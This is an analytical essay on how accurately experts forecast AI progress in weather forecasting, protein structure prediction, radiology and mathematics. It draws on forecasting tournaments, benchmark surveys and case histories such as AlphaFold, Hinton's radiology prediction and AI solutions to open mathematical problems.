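NHC's public duties gave it reasons both to be cautious about machine-learned models and to adopt them. It is responsible for warnings that people's lives depend on, which favours steady forecasts and familiar tools. But a 1993 US law requires agencies to set performance targets, and NHC narrowly missed its 2025 target for two-day Atlantic track error, with an error of 99 km against a target of 96 km. Such targets make it hard to ignore a model with an error of 77 km on a slightly smaller set of forecasts.

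NHC forecasters relied on the model because it had scored well for a season, even though they didn't understand why it was right. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that not knowing why "makes us a little uncomfortable".

Budgets were less of an obstacle than with earlier innovations, because a model that needs 0.3 per cent of the GFS's computing can run beside it without a new supercomputer. NOAA will realize little of the saving in computing, however, as long as it keeps running the GFS.

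### Does adoption in safety-critical fields take decades?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind the technology. They looked at about 50 software applications that make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Complex models are hard to test for every situation that may arise. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

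Weather forecasting is safety-critical by any ordinary standard, yet two major agencies put learned models into official service, one in about two years and the other in about three. Even counting from Dueben and Bauer's 2018 experiment, it took only about seven years. This case is a counterexample to the claim as a general rule for safety-critical fields.

A defender can reply that weather services were unusually ready. They had decades of clean data in ERA5, and they could check forecasts against the actual weather within days, whereas a hospital may use software for years before anyone checks it against outcomes. Their users also already compared a dozen models, so NHC could add the DeepMind model to an existing table.

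All of this is true but incomplete. ECMWF also had data, daily scores and expert users in the 1990s, yet ensembles and 4D-Var still took more than a decade to get from theory to official service. It also helped that learned models needed little computing power to run and could work alongside the existing ones.

Running old and new models side by side also weakens the table as evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. They distinguish an organisation's decision to adopt a tool from the tool's spread through society. The table mostly records adoption decisions by rich agencies, whereas the World Meteorological Organization has more than 190 member states and territories. At NHC a person still decides every official forecast, and both ECMWF and NOAA still run their physics-based models. A fairer test of "decades" would be the date when most national services rely on learned forecasts, or when a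 major one issues hurricane warnings without a forecaster's approval. NHC's Hogsett answered the question of whether AI would eventually replace human forecasters with "a resounding 'no'", but gave no date for checking that prediction.

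## How forecasts of AI fared in protein folding, radiology and mathematics

Most of the weather experts who put an opinion in writing in 2020 and 2021 expected learned models to take much longer than they did, but one field cannot show whether experts usually err in that direction. A leading specialist in protein structure also underestimated the pace of progress, while a famous forecast about radiology overestimated it. In mathematics, participants in a 2022 tournament gave numerical probabilities.

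### AlphaFold and the CASP contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have long tried to calculate it from the protein's sequence of amino acids. Since 1994 they have tested their methods in CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet published.

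The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100:

$$\mathrm{GDT\_TS} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8)$$

P_d is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within d ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their true positions, after software has aligned the predicted and true structures as closely as possible. If 60 per cent are within 1 Å, 80 per cent within 2 Å, 95 per cent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is about 84. Random predictions score around 20. Above 90, the remaining differences are about as large as the experimental errors, according to *DeepMind and CASP14*, from the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr).

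Scores hardly moved for about ten years, then rose in 2014 and 2016. DeepMind first entered in 2018 and won with a system called AlphaFold, whose median score on the hardest targets was 58.9. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who also competed that year, calculated that AlphaFold had advanced the field about 1.8 times as much as was usual for a recent contest. If that pace continued, AlQuraishi (2018) wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, people might call the problem solved within four years, at least for a protein's overall shape, with an average score of about 85. But AlQuraishi saw no real reason to expect the pace to continue without new conceptual breakthroughs. Laboratories were not producing new structures at an increasing rate, so waiting for more data would not help, and the gain from DeepMind joining the field would not recur.

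AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest with a median score of 92.4 over all targets and 87 on the hardest. It made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi (2020) recalls guessing beforehand that the median would be about 80, having heard only that DeepMind would declare the problem solved. AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 on most targets until the late 2020s. That longer forecast deserves less weight than the four-year one because AlQuraishi did not write it down at the time.

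The reasons for caution were much like those in weather forecasting. Data was scarce, breakthroughs seemed necessary, and AlQuraishi might even have said that this accuracy would require physical simulation. The scarcity of known structures mattered less than it seemed because DeepMind got more information from the sequences of related proteins. Earlier methods reduced these sequences to summary statistics before feeding them to a network, whereas AlphaFold 2 used the raw sequences and selected which ones to use.

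AlQuraishi had also predicted a typical error of 4 Å by 2022. AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.6 Å, but he judged in 2020 that his prediction was about right for the next-best group. The trend had been a fair guide to the field, but the best result depends on the leading team.

AlQuraishi explained the miss by saying that protein structure had been a scientific problem, not an engineering one. Engineers usually know which pieces they need, so they can estimate how long the work will take. Nobody knows the route to solving a scientific problem, which may take a year, a decade or a century. This uncertainty is a good reason to forecast a wide range of dates, but experts who cannot see a route often give a late date instead.

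Whether AlphaFold 2 "solved" protein folding also depends on what "solved" means. It could predict the shape of most single protein chains, given the sequences of related proteins. It did not handle complexes of several proteins, or show how a chain folds. Stanford HAI's *AI has sped biological discovery* describes a tool that works most of the time but whose output still needs checking. A predicted structure can also have a high GDT_TS and be wrong at the few atoms where the protein does its chemical work, much as a forecast can have a good Z500 score and predict rain poorly.

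### Radiology

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten.

Even the longer deadline has passed, and hospitals want more radiologists than before. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was 48 per cent higher than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since the forecast. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong on timing but not on direction.

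The trial evidence fits Hinton's forecast better. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 on a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut the work of reading images by 44 per cent. But the trial did not test AI alone, and mammograms are only one of the many kinds of image that radiologists read.

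Better software need not reduce the number of radiologists. Suppose they spend a share r of their time reading images, AI cuts that work by a fraction c, and the number of scans grows by a factor d. The number of radiologists needed changes by a factor of

$$N = d\,(1 - r\,c)$$

Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time reading images. With the Swedish saving of 44 per cent, the total work would fall to 1 − 0.36 × 0.44 = 0.84 of its previous level, so hospitals could do the same work with 16 per cent fewer radiologists. If they also did 20 per cent more scans, they would need about 1 per cent more radiologists than before. The Swedish figure comes from screening and may not apply elsewhere, but even a system that did all the reading would leave 64 per cent of the work.

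Someone who read only the scores on other medical tests might repeat Hinton's mistake about radiologists and conclude that doctors would soon be out of work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an AI system that diagnosed at least 80 per cent of 304 difficult published cases, on which 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. But the physicians were generalists who could not use a search engine or consult colleagues, and the cases were extreme.

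### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants, who had an incentive to be accurate, were either experts in subjects such as AI and climate or "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record on many topics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

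Groups of forecasters predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. They also predicted how high language models would score on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group gave to the actual outcomes.

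| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts had 0.84, while a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Both groups did badly, but the experts gave the actual outcome almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

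The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised all the scores at once. The results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, but these figures overstate how badly the forecasts did because they assume independence.

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent, according to the description of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold prediction market that grew out of their dispute.

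Forecasters changed their predictions substantially once the evidence improved. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, a silver medal, after experts had translated the problems into formal language and the computers had run for days. By March 2025, 21 forecasters had answered the Metaculus question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024), and their median date was December 2025. That July a DeepMind model scored 35 points, a gold medal, working in ordinary language within the students' time limit. The model was not public at the time, so this was not quite the event they were forecasting, but the forecasters were now wrong by months at most.

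A larger set of forecasts for 2025 shows the same improvement at short range. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected rapid progress.

| Question for the end of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
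| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks and too high on software. The respondents had chosen to take a survey for people interested in AI, so they were probably more hopeful than the tournament's superforecasters. They also had to forecast only one year ahead instead of three.

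### From Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

People disagreed about how much harder unsolved research problems would be for AI than olympiad problems, which have known answers. A commenter under *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* guessed that the extra difficulty was much smaller than the gap between the successive language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. The mathematician Daniel Litt was more guarded in the Epoch AI interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*.

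In February 2026, 11 mathematicians gave AI systems a week to solve ten research problems. No system came close to solving them all, and Scientific American concluded that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted its technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. On 22 September, Auffinger (2026) wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* that none of his colleagues could predict where they would be in two years, or even three months.

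Two weeks later OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. The list included 90 of the 500 most important problems in mathematics, according to an AI-made ranking. Xiaolei Wu, who works in group theory, found nearly all the field's major open problems on the list. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Wu wrote, "I had expected this day to arrive," but had thought it would come about a year later. Tim Santens had regarded one of the results as "complete science fiction".

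On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, 16 times the previous peak rate of four in a year. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025, so the six months amounted to over 30 years of progress. AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity is ten years of progress, which the jump in weather forecast accuracy did not reach.

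OpenAI's model solved 9 per cent of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted. Someone who gave each problem a 9 per cent chance would have been well calibrated, and should have expected some 370 solutions even though each one was unlikely. Mathematicians who judged their own problem safe were right nine times out of ten, but if all of them had reasoned that way, the field would have expected no wave of solutions.

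Solving a problem took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole attempt cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Forty-two per cent of the results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People have to check the rest, and OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14.

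Proofs are still only part of a mathematician's work. Nicholas Williams pointed out in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians also decide which conjectures are good and try to understand the subject. Henry Wilton expected that checking and digesting the new papers would take months. The results of 2026 settle the forecast that AI would soon solve famous problems, but not the forecast that universities would need fewer mathematicians.

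### Five features in four fields

| Feature | Weather | Protein structure | Mathematics | Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, clean archive | Yes, ERA5 | Yes, public databases of structures and sequences | Yes, published problems and proofs | Many images, but scattered among hospitals |
| One agreed score | Yes, such as Z500 error | Yes, GDT_TS | Yes, a correct answer or a valid proof | Only for single tasks |
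| Cheap repeated tests | Yes, every day | Yes, on known structures, plus CASP every two years | Yes, often within hours | No, large trials take years |
| Several competing teams | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with hundreds of products |
| What the score covers | The forecast, but not assimilation or warnings | The shape of single proteins | Solving stated problems | Reading some kinds of image |
| Best-known forecasts | Too cautious | Too cautious | Too cautious | Too bold |

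The first three features were present in the fields where forecasters underestimated AI progress. A network can learn from an archive, and developers can use an agreed score to see what to improve. Quick tests let them discard a bad design in days, whereas trials in radiology take much longer.

Competition was present in all four fields, so it cannot explain why radiology came out differently. It may still explain some of the excessive caution elsewhere. If n teams each have an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

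$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If ten teams each have a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. The true figure is lower because real teams share ideas and obstacles, so their chances are not independent. But a specialist who correctly judges each approach unlikely to succeed can still be wrong to call success in the field unlikely. AlQuraishi's forecast matched the result of the second-best team but not that of the best.

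The last feature depends more on the question being forecast than on the field. In all four fields, the score measures only part of the job. Experts underestimated how well AI would score, while Hinton overestimated what a good score would mean for a profession. If Hinton had forecast only that AI would help doctors find more breast cancers by 2026, the Swedish trial would count in his favor.

For comparison with AI, the tournament's participants also forecast climate technology, and they overestimated its progress. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Progress in these technologies depends on building and running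 expensive plants, so nobody can try hundreds of designs in a week. This fits the pattern of faster progress in fields where tests are quick and inexpensive.

AI companies' revenue fits this pattern less well. It is a real-world effect rather than a benchmark score, yet the survey's median forecast was only about half the true figure. Companies can sell a tool that does part of a job, so revenue can grow quickly long before AI replaces anyone. It would therefore be a poor rule to assume that forecasters expect too little of AI on benchmarks and too much of it everywhere else.

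### Chosen cases and different kinds of forecaster

These four cases are too few to generalize from, and they were chosen because their outcomes were striking. Only the radiology forecast was an overestimate, so anything peculiar to radiology could seem to explain it, including regulation, legal liability or the habits of hospitals. With five features and only four cases, it is also easy to find a pattern that fits by chance.

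Collections of questions written before the outcomes were known are a better test. Open Philanthropy published an analysis that pooled the AI questions from Metaculus tournaments and looked at where each true answer fell within the range that forecasters had predicted. The answers were spread about evenly, with no evidence of bias either way. If forecasters had usually been too cautious, the answers would have bunched at the end that meant faster progress. This rules out a simple law that forecasters always underestimate AI. It does not contradict the 2022 tournament, because the analysis used the final forecasts before each question closed, and those forecasters may have had much more recent evidence than the tournament's participants.

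Famous successes are also over-represented. AlphaFold became famous partly because it was a surprise, whereas few people remember correct forecasts that nothing would happen. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds that AI has repeatedly gone from well below experts to their level or above in one to two years, but this finding covers only cases "where crossings happen". The Forecasting Research Institute also scored forecasts of events that didn't happen. Across its 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, because many of the possible events never occurred. Cautious forecasts are therefore usually accurate, but the AI benchmarks were exceptions.

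A less obvious bias is towards fields with an agreed score, because without one it is hard to say whether a forecast was wrong. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 that used identically worded questions, which should make them easy to compare. Yet in a discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, people argued over whether AI had won at the video game StarCraft, since DeepMind's program could beat 99.8 per cent of players but not the champions. A table of clear hits and misses leaves out such disputes, and so makes scores look more important than they are. The climate technology forecasts help a little to offset this bias, because a price per kilogram is as clear as any benchmark and those forecasts still erred in the opposite direction, by overestimating progress.

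The forecasters also had different kinds of expertise. AlQuraishi and most of the weather sceptics knew their own field's obstacles in detail. Hinton was an AI specialist who knew more about how fast neural networks were improving than about radiologists' daily work. The errors may therefore differ between the four fields because of who made the forecasts rather than the fields themselves.

Contests in which different groups answer the same questions can separate the two explanations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine-learning researchers also underestimated it at first, but their forecasts had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters' had not. In the 2022 tournament, the experts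 were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology, so they differed more in the size of their errors than in the direction. This conclusion is based on only four AI questions and two climate questions. The tournament's next batch of questions, including ones on the cost of hydrogen and the arrival of advanced AI, resolves in 2030.
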